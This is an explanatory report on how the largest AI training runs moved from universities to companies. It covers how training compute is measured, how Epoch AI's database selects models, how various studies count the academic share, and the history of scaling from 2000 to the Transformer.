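# The declining academic share of large AI training runs and the concentration of computing power in companies

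## What a training run is and how computing power is counted

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) reports that universities' share of the AI models that took the most computing power to train fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% by the early 2020s. By then companies produced most of these models, and a handful of companies now also own most of the world's AI chips. Judging this shift requires knowing what a training run is and how researchers measure its size.

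### Inside a training run

The models in this report are neural networks. A neural network is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) as input and predicts the next token.

The parameters start as random numbers, and a training run is the complete process of fitting them to data. In the forward pass, the computer feeds a batch of text through the network and compares each predicted token with the one that actually came next. In the backward pass, it works back through the network to calculate whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have reduced the error. It then adjusts each parameter a little in the better direction and fetches the next batch. In the standard setup of *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish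 and colleagues, 2020), one batch held 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, and a run went through 250,000 batches.

Developers now usually train models in two phases. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, describes pre-training on large general datasets as the phase that gives a model its broad grasp of language or images. Post-training adapts the model to particular tasks, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is updated based on the score each answer receives.

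Training consists of simple arithmetic in enormous quantities, and AI chips are processors that do much of it in parallel. The H100, which the chipmaker Nvidia released in 2022, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. That would take 25 years on a single H100 running at 40% of its top speed, a normal rate for large runs, or nine days on a thousand of them. The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At the same rate per chip, it would take 100,000 H100s nearly five months.

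A developer with few chips can compensate by training for longer, but only up to a point. Chips and training methods improve so fast that a run past a certain length would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates this limit at about nine months, with a range of six to fourteen. The training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate it would reach the limit around 2027. After that, extra computing power has to come from more or faster chips.

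Training a large model also takes many chips because the model does not fit in one chip's memory. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3's parameters alone take up 350 gigabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Engineers therefore split the model across many chips, which must exchange intermediate results throughout the run. Besiroglu and colleagues note that this splitting is hard to design, and that dedicated engineers often have to fix the problem by hand when hardware fails during a run.

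### Experiments before the run, inference after it

The training run that produces a released model follows a long search, in which developers train small models to find out which designs and data work. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) compared trial models with 1.3 billion parameters. (A GPU is the most common kind of AI chip.) Each trial took less than a three-hundredth of the arithmetic that went into GPT-3.

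A single trial costs little, but the combined cost of many trials is substantial. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Final runs made up 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that were not released.

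The MiniMax figure is uncertain. About 40% of the company's training total comes from one video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could only estimate within a tenfold range. Without the company's video models, the share drops to about 12%. The percentages also measure spending rather than operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger part of the operations than of the spending. Even so, a list of finished runs leaves out most of the computing that a leading developer pays for.

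Inference is the use of the finished model. Someone types a question and the network computes an answer, token by token. This needs only the forward pass, so each token takes about a third as much computing as in training. Once users have put roughly three times as many tokens through a model as it trained on, inference has therefore taken more computing than the training run. For GPT-3, that happens at around 900 billion tokens. OpenAI, which has about a billion users, split its computing power roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction somewhat because the model generates large amounts of text during training, but that computing counts towards the training run.

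### Counting the arithmetic

The basic unit of calculation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measure the total amount of calculation, while FLOP per second measure a chip's speed. In this field, "compute" means the amount of calculation that a run uses or that hardware makes available.

For language models a simple rule gives the total. In the forward pass each token meets each parameter once: the chip multiplies a value by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as much. The chip has to work out how the error depends on the parameters and also how it depends on the values that pass between the layers of the network, and each of these calculations is about as large as the forward pass. That adds 4 FLOP. Hence the approximation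 that Kaplan and colleagues used:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI presented the model, calculates its training compute in an appendix as 6 × 1.746 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the network relates the tokens of a text to one another, because attention typically takes less than 10% of the total computation in models of this kind. It also assumes that every token uses every parameter. "Mixture of experts" models send each token through only part of the network, so for these Epoch AI counts only the active part. Epoch AI does not adjust for precision, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 16-bit numbers, although a chip performs 8-bit operations about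 twice as fast.

Parameter counts are easier to quote than FLOP, but they ignore the amount of training data. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and its Chinchilla only 70 billion, but the two runs took almost the same compute because Chinchilla trained on about four times as many tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.63 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. Parameter counts are also a poor guide to ability. Stanford HAI reports that Olmo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, matches Grok 4, with 3 trillion, on several benchmarks (standard tests).

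Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, probably in part because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish theirs. Outsiders can still estimate training compute, which has kept rising. Compute is also useful for working out who can afford to train what, because it can be converted into chips and hours, and so into money.

### Owning, renting and using chips

Converting a training run's total FLOP into chip time requires the chip's speed. Manufacturers publish peak speeds, which for the H100 are 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision and 1,979 trillion at 8-bit. Large runs typically reach 30 to 50% of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, GPT-3's training would take about 220,000 hours of H100 time.

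Companies own many kinds of chip, so Epoch AI measures their holdings in H100-equivalents. It divides the combined peak 8-bit speed of all the hardware by the peak 8-bit speed of one H100. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents and Amazon's Trainium2 as about 0.66. According to an estimate in Stanford HAI's report, the world total had reached roughly 17.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

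Peak speed is a crude measure of computing power. The H800, which Nvidia designed for sale in China under American export controls, counts as a full H100 because it has the same peak speed, although its memory and its links to other chips are slower. Memory and links can matter a great deal in inference. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year when memory and links were taken into account, compared with 2.6-fold for peak speed alone.

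OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they train on from cloud companies, which run data centres and sell chip time. An H100 rented for a little over $2 an hour during 2024. Because developers often use chips they don't own, Epoch AI keeps two datasets. *AI Chip Owners* credits a chip to the company that owns it, even if another company does all the work on it, and the other dataset covers the developers that use the chips. For example, Amazon had installed some 700,000 Trainium2 chips at a campus in Indiana by the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates to be equivalent to about 470,000 H100s. Anthropic is the main user of these chips, and probably the only one, so they are counted under Amazon in the first dataset and under Anthropic in the second.

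Neither tally is exact. Google's chips serve its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, but also its search engine, its advertising business and outside customers, including Anthropic. Epoch AI can only estimate the split. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, it is also debatable which company's use that is. Epoch AI leaves that computing out of OpenAI's total but includes the comparable part for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for it. This choice can change an estimate by 10 to 25%.

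Renting also lets a university carry out a large run without its own data centre, provided it has the money for the hours and people who can keep thousands of chips working together.

### Epoch AI's database of notable models

Much of the evidence on who trains the large models goes back to a single collection. Epoch AI's researchers first assembled it for Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, and by June 2026 it held 3,545 models. To get in, a model must have learned from data in an actual training run, and reliable documentation of it must exist. Epoch AI marks an entry as notable if it passes any one of these tests:

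- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is higher;
- more than a million monthly users;
- the best performance of its time, usually on a recognised benchmark;
- comparable historical importance.

Staff may also add a model at their discretion. When a model comes in several sizes, they prefer the version that used the most compute.

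The criteria for calling a model notable have changed over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) still sets the citation threshold at 1,000, whereas Besiroglu and colleagues, who worked with an earlier set of 650 models, set it at the top tenth of AI publications from the same period. Two counts of notable models can therefore differ only because they use different criteria. Definitions of "large" also vary. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) uses "large-scale" for runs of at least 10²³ FLOP, a fixed threshold that more models cross every year, and "frontier" for models that were in the top ten by compute when they were released. Besiroglu and colleagues call a model large-scale if it is in the top quarter of its contemporaries.

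Developers often do not report their compute, so Epoch AI estimates it. Its preferred method is to count operations, using the rule of six or a more detailed version of it. If that is not possible, its staff multiply the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed they assume the chips reached. For example, OpenAI disclosed that training iGPT-L, a version of its image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 chip-days on V100s, an older type of Nvidia chip, but it did not disclose the precision of the arithmetic. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30% of peak speed, which gave an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. If a company discloses almost nothing, the staff fit a curve to the benchmark scores of models with known compute and use it to find the compute that would match the undisclosed model's scores.

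Each record has a label for its uncertainty. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of about 31, in each case with 90% confidence. The estimate for GPT-4, for which Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports, is speculative. Errors of that size would make a close comparison between two companies unreliable. They affect the academic share less, because it is clear which organisation trained GPT-4, and a wrong estimate matters only if it puts a model on the wrong side of the threshold for a large run.

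The way models are selected for the database is a more serious concern. Stanford HAI, which takes its own counts from this database, warns that it is "not a census of all AI models". Epoch AI's staff find entries through literature reviews, conference proceedings, company announcements and a weekly automated search. The database has only 215 models from before 2010, mostly ones mentioned in textbooks and reviews, which may favour university work that later scholars thought important. In recent years the selection may favour companies instead, because a model that cost a million dollars to train or has a million users can qualify without any publication, and few university models meet either criterion. Both biases would exaggerate the decline in the academic share of notable models. The academic share of the very largest recent runs should be more reliable, because a run above the cost threshold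 qualifies regardless of who paid for it, although the database omits models that companies train but never announce.

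## Measuring the academic share

The academic share is the fraction of listed models that universities built. It depends on which models are listed, how large a model must be to count, and who is credited with a model that several organisations built together. Researchers have made these choices differently. Every count of large models shows the academic share falling steeply, but the counts are not independent, because most use Epoch AI's database or an early version of it.

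### Counts of large models

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, labelled training runs as academic or industrial and plotted the academic proportion over time. They used a list of compute estimates that OpenAI published in 2018 and other researchers later extended. In most cases they labelled a run by the employer of the paper's first author, who in AI research has usually done most of the work. If the first author worked for both a university and a company, they counted the run as industrial, because in their experience researchers with access to both prefer the company's machines.

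On the chart, the academic share of large experiments drops sharply, while the compute these experiments use grows more than 300,000-fold in a decade. The line is fitted with LOWESS, a smoothing method that estimates the value at each date mainly from the runs closest to that date. LOWESS handles scattered data well but spreads an abrupt change over several years, so the curve is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size or timing.

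Ganguli and colleagues warn of sampling bias in their list, which has no compute estimates for the models that companies run in search engines, recommendation systems and self-driving cars. If a search company was already training larger models in 2010 than any university, the real academic share started lower than the curve shows and has fallen less since then.

The most quoted figures come from a *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, who took the ten models with the most parameters in each year and averaged the results over three years. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces the article and comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE), where Ahmed and Thompson worked. *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, a follow-up from the American think tank Brookings, repeats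 the result that companies made 11% of the biggest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021.

The 11% figure suggests that the early data include few models. Ten models a year for three years would make thirty, and no whole number of models out of thirty rounds to 11%. At least one of the years around 2010 therefore probably had fewer than ten models of known size, so the "ten largest" for that year included all of them.

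Besiroglu and colleagues instead ranked models by compute and kept those in the top quarter of their contemporaries. The fall in the academic share from about 65% to about 10%, cited at the start of this report, comes from this sample. Teams made up only of company researchers have trained most of these models since 2017, including about 81% in 2022. Joint teams of university and company researchers have accounted for about 20% since 2012, up from less than 10% in the early 2000s. These percentages do not add up to 100 because they cover different spans of years.

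To limit the database's bias towards companies, Besiroglu and colleagues left out models that qualified for it only through use or deployment, many of which were company models, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion and the protein model AlphaFold2. The academic share still fell sharply. A simpler count by parameters gives a similar result. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters that appeared in 2022, 16 came from companies alone and one from universities alone.

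### The count of all notable models

The most recent full-year figures come from Stanford HAI, which used a February 2026 copy of Epoch AI's database. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 87 came from industry, five from collaborations between industry and academia, one from academia and two from other organisations. Academia alone accounted for about 1%. The count has no size threshold, so it can include small models that meet one of the criteria for notability.

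Under the rule in its documentation, Epoch AI labels a model a collaboration between industry and academia if at least 30% of the authors come from each. A paper with seven company authors and three university authors qualifies, but one with eight and two does not.

This rule leaves out some university work. Stanford HAI also counts models by organisation. In that count, Tsinghua University has four of the 2025 models, the University of Illinois has three, and Hong Kong Polytechnic University and a research institute of the Chinese University of Hong Kong have one each. Universities therefore have nine credits, but only six models are labelled academic or collaborative. Two universities may have shared a model, but in other cases university authors probably made up less than 30%.

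The count for the latest year also tends to change. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 40 notable models from institutions in the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe, or 58 in total. In the following year's report, the total for 2024 was 98. Other countries account for some of the difference, but Epoch AI also keeps adding older models. Late additions may well favour universities, because a paper needs years to collect thousands of citations, whereas a model that cost more than a million dollars to train qualifies at once. The academic figure for 2025 could therefore rise a little.

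Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* continues the series into November 2026, an incomplete year. It uses the same database but groups the models differently, putting any combination of organisation types with fewer than 20 models under "Other". Two charts can therefore show different numbers for the same year even if they use the same records of who built each model.

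### Papers

Universities have kept a much larger share of AI publishing than of large models. Brookings reports that at ten leading AI conferences, the share of papers with at least one industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, so 62% still had none.

Some of that rise may come from larger teams. If 8% of authors work at companies and teams form at random, the chance that a paper has at least one company author is 1 − 0.92³, or 22%, for a team of three and 1 − 0.92⁶, or 39%, for a team of six. Doubling team size would therefore produce nearly the whole increase even if no researcher changed employer. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that teams grew steadily between 2005 and 2020 in both universities and companies.

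Real teams do not form at random, however. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, tested this on papers posted from 2021 to 2025 in the AI category of arXiv, an online repository where researchers share papers, often before peer review. If *a* is the proportion of all authors who work at universities and *b* the proportion who work at companies, a random team of *k* authors includes both kinds with this probability:

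1 − (1 − *a*)^*k* − (1 − *b*)^*k* + (1 − *a* − *b*)^*k*

The formula subtracts the teams with no university author and the teams with no company author, then adds back the teams with neither, because it subtracted them twice. Maganur and Kejriwal divided the observed proportion of mixed papers by this expected proportion. The result was well below 1 in all the main subfields, so university and company researchers write papers together less often than chance would predict. Team growth therefore probably explains less of the rise at conferences than the example suggests.

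In their data, the division of papers between universities and companies changed little from 2021 to 2025. University researchers alone wrote 62% of the papers with known affiliations in 2021 and 65% in 2025, while company researchers alone wrote 9% in both years. A language model sorted the papers by their authors' affiliations and got 93 out of 100 right in a check by hand. More than a third of the 2025 papers had no usable affiliation, but a hand-checked sample of 50 of these had a similar mix.

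Liang and colleagues found that papers written in 2015 by company researchers alone were 74% more likely than purely academic ones to be among the most cited 10% of AI papers. A database that selects models partly by citations will therefore overrepresent company work.

The share of papers written by university researchers alone has also fallen most where computing matters most. Besiroglu and colleagues searched about 1.2 million abstracts from 2012 to 2021 for computing-related words, such as "GPU" and "large-scale". Across the 25 largest subfields of machine learning, a 10% rise in the use of these words went with a 1.7% fall in that share. In language modelling the fall was 2.8%. The word list is not entirely neutral, since it includes "GPT", "Megatron" and "GShard", the names of systems from OpenAI, Nvidia and Google. Besiroglu and colleagues report that the general pattern holds under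 reasonable changes to the list.

### Benchmark records

A third kind of series tracks who built the model with the best published score on each benchmark. Brookings reports that across 20 benchmarks, covering tasks such as image recognition, translation and robotics, industry had the leading model 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% in 2022. Both figures include models that companies built with universities, so universities and other organisations held the lead without a company partner 10% of the time in 2022.

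Liang and colleagues examined 173 well-known language and vision models, selected by criteria much like Epoch AI's, and counted joint company-academic teams separately. Around 2012, most record-setting models came from universities. In 2022, company teams produced 25 such models and academic teams produced two.

A clever method can set a benchmark record with modest computing, and a very large model may not set any. Companies took over both benchmark records and large training runs, which suggests that university researchers could not make up for their smaller runs with better methods on these tasks. This evidence covers only tasks with public benchmarks, which researchers tend to build for problems that many groups are already working on.

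### The measures side by side

| Source | Sample | Threshold | Rule for credit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Published runs with compute estimates | Compute-intensive runs, no stated cut-off | Mainly first author's employer; industry if there are two | Academic share falls sharply |
| Brookings, models | Early version of Epoch AI's database | Ten largest by parameters, three-year average | Industry against all others | Industry: 11% in 2010, 96% in 2021 |
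| Besiroglu and colleagues | 650 notable models | Top quarter of contemporaries by compute | Academia, industry, collaboration or other | Academia: about 65% in the early 2010s, about 10% in the early 2020s |
| Stanford HAI | 95 notable models from 2025 | None beyond notability | Collaboration if each side has 30% of authors | Industry 87, collaboration 5, academia 1, other 2 |
| Brookings, papers | Ten leading conferences | None | Industry if any author works there | Industry: 22% in 2000, 38% in 2020 |
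| Brookings, benchmarks | 20 benchmarks | Best score | Industry, alone or jointly | Industry: 26% in 2013, 90% in 2022 |
| Liang and colleagues | 173 language and vision models | Record performance | Joint teams separate | 2022: industry 25, academia 2 |
| Maganur and Kejriwal | 28,370 papers from 2025 with known affiliations | None | Mixed if both sides have an author | Academia 65%, mixed 26%, industry 9% |

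### Why the figures for 2010 differ

If companies made only 11% of the largest models in 2010, everyone else made 89%, but Besiroglu and colleagues put the academic share at about 65% in the early 2010s. If the 11% covers only models that companies built alone, the 89% includes collaborations. Besiroglu and colleagues classify about 20% of large models as collaborations, and adding these to the academic share gives about 85%, which closes most of the gap. If the 11% includes collaborations, the gap remains and must come from how each count selects its large models.

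One count ranks models by parameters and the other by compute, and the two rankings can differ greatly. Google's word2vec, published in 2013, represents each word as a list of numbers. Liang and colleagues put its large version at 6.92 billion parameters, at a time when most leading models had fewer than a billion. But word2vec is essentially a lookup table, and each training step changes only the entries for a few words. It therefore ranks much higher by parameters than by compute.

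The cut-offs also behave differently as the database grows. The ten largest models are nearly all of the list in a year with 12 models, but only a tenth of it in a year with 100, while the top quarter grows from three models to 25. A top-ten count thus compares almost every known model from around 2010 with only the very largest from 2021, the group where companies' share is highest. Some of the rise from 11% to 96% comes from this narrower selection. A top-quarter count is a better measure of change over time because it keeps the same relative standard.

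### What the data allow for 2000 to 2010

The data for the first decade of the century include too few models to give a reliable yearly academic share of large models. Epoch AI's 2022 study of compute trends had compute estimates for only 19 models from 1952 to 2009, and the top quarter of these is about five models. Another seven models came from 2010 and 2011. Their top quarter would be about two models, so the academic share could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

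The database has since grown, but not enough to solve the problem. Epoch AI records training compute for 38% of all entries. If the same proportion holds for the 215 models from before 2010, about 80 models spread over some sixty years have a known compute figure.

The 65% figure for the early 2010s also has a wide margin of error. If it came from a random sample of 20 models, 13 of them academic, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 43% and 82%. Even the bottom of that range is far above the 10% of the early 2020s, so the academic share clearly fell, though the size of the fall is less certain.

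Most of the large models in the published record from 2000 to 2010 probably came from universities and other organisations outside industry. The data do not show whether the academic share rose or fell within the decade. The conference series is more reliable for these years because it counts papers and does not depend on compute estimates.

### Hard cases

If a paper has eight company authors and two university authors, and one of the university researchers is the first author, its training run could be classified in three ways. Ganguli and colleagues would normally label it academic. Epoch AI would most likely count it as industry, because university researchers are only 20% of the authors, too few for a collaboration under its rule. Maganur and Kejriwal would call it mixed.

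Whether a model counts as academic can also depend on whether it is classified by its authors or by the owner of the hardware. Besiroglu and colleagues considered ProtT5-XXL, which was trained on protein sequences, the largest self-supervised model from an academically led team. (A self-supervised model learns by predicting hidden or upcoming parts of its data, as language models do.) Training it took less than 1% of the compute used for the largest industry model. The team used supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, so classifying by hardware owner would make it a government run. All the model counts above go by authors or their organisations, so an academic share of 10% does not mean that 10% of large models were trained on university computers.

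BLOOM, a large multilingual language model from 2022, came from BigScience, an international project whose members were volunteers or took part by agreement with their employers. GENCI, a French public body that provides supercomputing for research, supported the project. Epoch AI has a "research collective" category for such groups, so BLOOM does not have to be classified as academic or industrial. If those were the only two categories, classifying models by first author would assign the work of hundreds of people to one person's employer.

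When Ganguli and colleagues wrote their paper, the largest language models that anyone could freely download came from BigScience and from EleutherAI, another research collective. Such groups don't fit neatly into a division between universities and companies. State-backed institutes are also hard to classify. Besiroglu and colleagues note that many of the large models from outside industry come from Chinese research organisations, including the government-sponsored Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

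Studies have used opposite rules to classify researchers who work for both a university and a company. Ganguli and colleagues count a first author with both posts as industrial, while Liang and colleagues count such an author as academic. The rule affected 1,277 of 29,131 cases, or about 4%, in Liang and colleagues' data on joint papers, and leaving those cases out did not change the findings. The choice could matter more for large training runs because there are few of them. For a study of whose computers were used, the industrial label is probably right more often, but it hides the university's contribution of people and ideas.

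A university can also fine-tune, or train further, a model that a company has already trained. Epoch AI lists a base model for 19% of its entries, and its figure for training compute includes both the original training and the fine-tuning. Ranking models by that figure could credit a university with computing that a company paid for, which would make the academic share look too high.

The credit rules can change the academic share only by a limited amount, and that amount has shrunk. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters in 2022, six came neither from companies alone nor from universities alone. Counting all six as academic would raise the share from 4% to 30%. For the 95 notable models of 2025, counting every collaboration and every "other" model as academic would raise it only from 1% to 8%.

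## How the largest training runs moved to companies, 2000 to 2020

Until about 2014, a student with a few graphics cards could do a training run as large as almost any that a company published. Developers did not yet know how to make hundreds of chips work usefully on one model, so a bigger budget helped little. Company researchers largely solved that problem between 2015 and 2017. After that, the size of a run depended mainly on how many chips its developer could pay for.

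### One machine or 1,500, 2000 to 2011

In the 2000s most learning systems fit on a single university computer. According to the trend line in Epoch AI's 2022 study, training a typical notable model in 2010 took about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which one H100 would complete in under two seconds. Before 2010 training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Runs grew mainly because computers got faster, and universities could buy the same computers as companies.

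*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) presented a language model that Google's translation team built from about two trillion words to help translation software choose fluent sentences. Other groups had usually worked with a few billion words at most, according to a post by Google researchers that KDnuggets (2006) reprinted. The model was a table of counts, with no neural network. To score a possible next word, the software took the four words before it and divided the number of times all five had appeared in that order by the number of times the first four had. If the five had never appeared in that order, it dropped the earliest word, tried again with the shorter sequence and multiplied the score by 0.4. This method, which the paper named "stupid backoff", skips the corrections that would turn the scores into true probabilities, so it needs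 little enough computation to handle enormous amounts of text. Google processed the two trillion words in about a day on 1,500 machines.

Almost no university could have given one project 1,500 machines, but counting takes little arithmetic. At about five additions per word, two trillion words need about 10¹³ operations, a sixtieth of what a typical neural network used in 2010. A ranking by FLOP would therefore put Google's model near the bottom. Google's advantage was in storage and memory, and better software later reduced it. By 2013, one machine with 140 gigabytes of memory could build a model of this kind from 126 billion words in 2.8 days.

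Neural networks, like video games, require many simple calculations at once. GPUs, which were designed for video games, could do this arithmetic cheaply. Microsoft researchers had trained image-recognition networks on GPUs by 2006, and university groups soon used GPUs for networks that were large for the time. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), at Stanford University, reported in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* that their GPU program trained large networks up to 70 times faster than a program on an ordinary two-core processor. A network with 100 million parameters took about a day to train instead of several weeks.

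In Switzerland, Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier, Luca Gambardella and Jürgen Schmidhuber used GPUs in 2010 to set a record on MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits. Their network was an old, simple kind, but much larger than earlier ones. Epoch AI cites results like this one as a reason to date the start of modern deep learning to 2010 rather than the more common 2012.

### Two graphics cards and 16,000 processor cores

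The more common date comes from AlexNet, an image-recognition network that Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student at the University of Toronto, built with Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia gaming cards. *AI and compute* (2018), an OpenAI study of the computing used for well-known results, estimates that the training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Ganguli and colleagues note that AlexNet was one of the larger AI models of its time, yet the run cost only a few thousand dollars on a single desktop machine. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the correct label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for about 15% of the images, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Most researchers in image recognition soon switched to neural networks.

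A few months earlier, Google had used much more hardware. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million images, using 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores for three days. Although the images were unlabelled, parts of the network came to respond to faces and to cats. In Educating Silicon's blog post *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a Google employee attributed the advance to "throwing more computation at the problem".

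Google's cluster was enormous, but the training run may have used relatively little computation. Training a network with a billion connections on 10 million images takes roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per pass, by the rule of six. The cluster would have needed about eight passes to match the total computation of Krizhevsky's two graphics cards.

A Stanford group led by Adam Coates soon showed that much of the cluster was unnecessary. Their 2013 paper, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, combined "scaling out" (adding machines) with "scaling up" (using GPUs to do more arithmetic per machine) by linking a few GPU machines with a fast network. Three machines trained a network with a billion connections in a couple of days, and sixteen could train one with 11 billion. Andrew Ng co-wrote the 2009 Stanford paper, the Google paper and this one, so the knowledge moved easily between university and company.

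### Making hundreds of chips useful, 2014 to 2017

In 2014 the best-known university and company runs still used about the same amount of computing power. By OpenAI's estimates, VGG, an image-recognition network from the University of Oxford, took about 10¹⁹ FLOP on four GPUs, and Google's translation network Seq2Seq took slightly less computation on eight GPUs.

Larger budgets could not yet make training runs much larger, because adding chips brought diminishing returns. The usual way to add chips is data parallelism, in which each chip holds a copy of the network and processes its own part of the batch, and the chips then average the adjustments they have calculated. More chips allow a larger batch and a more accurate average, but an adjustment based on ten times as much data is less than ten times as useful. OpenAI writes that this limited the value of larger runs between 2014 and 2016,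 when large-scale results used 10 to 100 GPUs.

Researchers then learned to train with much larger batches, while faster connections between chips made it easier to divide work among them. Researchers also adopted methods that split into independent jobs. In Neural Architecture Search, a Google project from 2016, a program proposed network designs. Google trained 12,800 small networks to test them, and the program used the scores to guide its next proposals. The search ran on 800 GPUs for 28 days and used 200 to 300 times as much compute as VGG. The small networks did not have to exchange results during training, so 800 GPUs were not much harder to use than eight. OpenAI counts the project as one result, although it was a search made up of thousands of training runs.

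Google also began to train at this scale for a product, its 2016 neural translation system, which replaced the older, count-based software in Google Translate. In the company's tests, the new system made about 60% fewer errors in several language pairs. The research version trained for nine days on 96 GPUs, or about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The public version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI used the geometric mean of 10 and 100, about 32, to estimate roughly 7 × 10²¹ FLOP for the public version. The true figure could be three times as large or a third as large.

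Epoch AI treats very large company runs from late 2015 on as a separate class, beginning with AlphaGo, the Go program made by Google's subsidiary DeepMind. DeepMind first trained a network to imitate human experts, then improved it through games against itself, and finally trained a second network to predict the winner from a given position. The three stages took about four weeks on 50 GPUs. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

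A rich university laboratory might have obtained 50 GPUs, but AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's 2017 successor, needed far more compute. It used no human games. The network suggested moves, and a search program looked several moves ahead to pick better ones. DeepMind trained the network on the search program's choices and then repeated the process with the stronger network. Most of the compute went into playing games of the network against itself, and millions of these can run in parallel on separate chips. The run took more than 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is over 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet and enough to train VGG about 15,000 times.

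Epoch AI quotes an outside estimate of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and warns that it is rough. OpenAI guessed in 2018 that the largest runs used hardware worth less than $10 million. Unlike universities, companies could also spread the expense across the services they ran for users. OpenAI points out that most neural-network computing at the time went to inference, so a company that bought chips to serve its users could also train on them.

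How sharply company runs separated from other runs is less certain. Epoch AI first picked out the "large-scale" models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match. It describes their lead over ordinary notable models as 10- to 100-fold in one passage and as 100- to 1,000-fold in another. Universities had not quite disappeared from this range. Two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2017, using millions of processor-hours on a publicly funded supercomputer in Pittsburgh. Epoch AI regards Libratus as a borderline large-scale case.

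### From the Transformer to GPT-2

In June 2017, a team of mostly Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models. They trained their larger version for three and a half days on eight GPUs, a run many universities could have carried out. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the part of the 2018 study that lists the underlying figures, puts the compute at about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than VGG had needed three years earlier. The Transformer changed the field because it could use far more hardware than earlier networks.

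Google's 2016 translation system was a recurrent network, which processes text one token at a time. After each token, it updates a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. Each update depends on the previous one, so the chips have to process the tokens in order, and adding more chips does not speed this up.

A Transformer's attention step draws on the earlier tokens directly instead of on a running summary, and gives more weight to the relevant ones. Within a layer, each token's result can be computed without the others' results, so a chip can process a whole text at once with a few large matrix multiplications, the operation that AI chips do fastest. During training the developer already has the full text, so the network can predict every token in it at the same time, provided the software hides the later tokens from each prediction. The number of sequential steps depends on the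 number of layers, which is 96 in GPT-3, and not on the length of the text.

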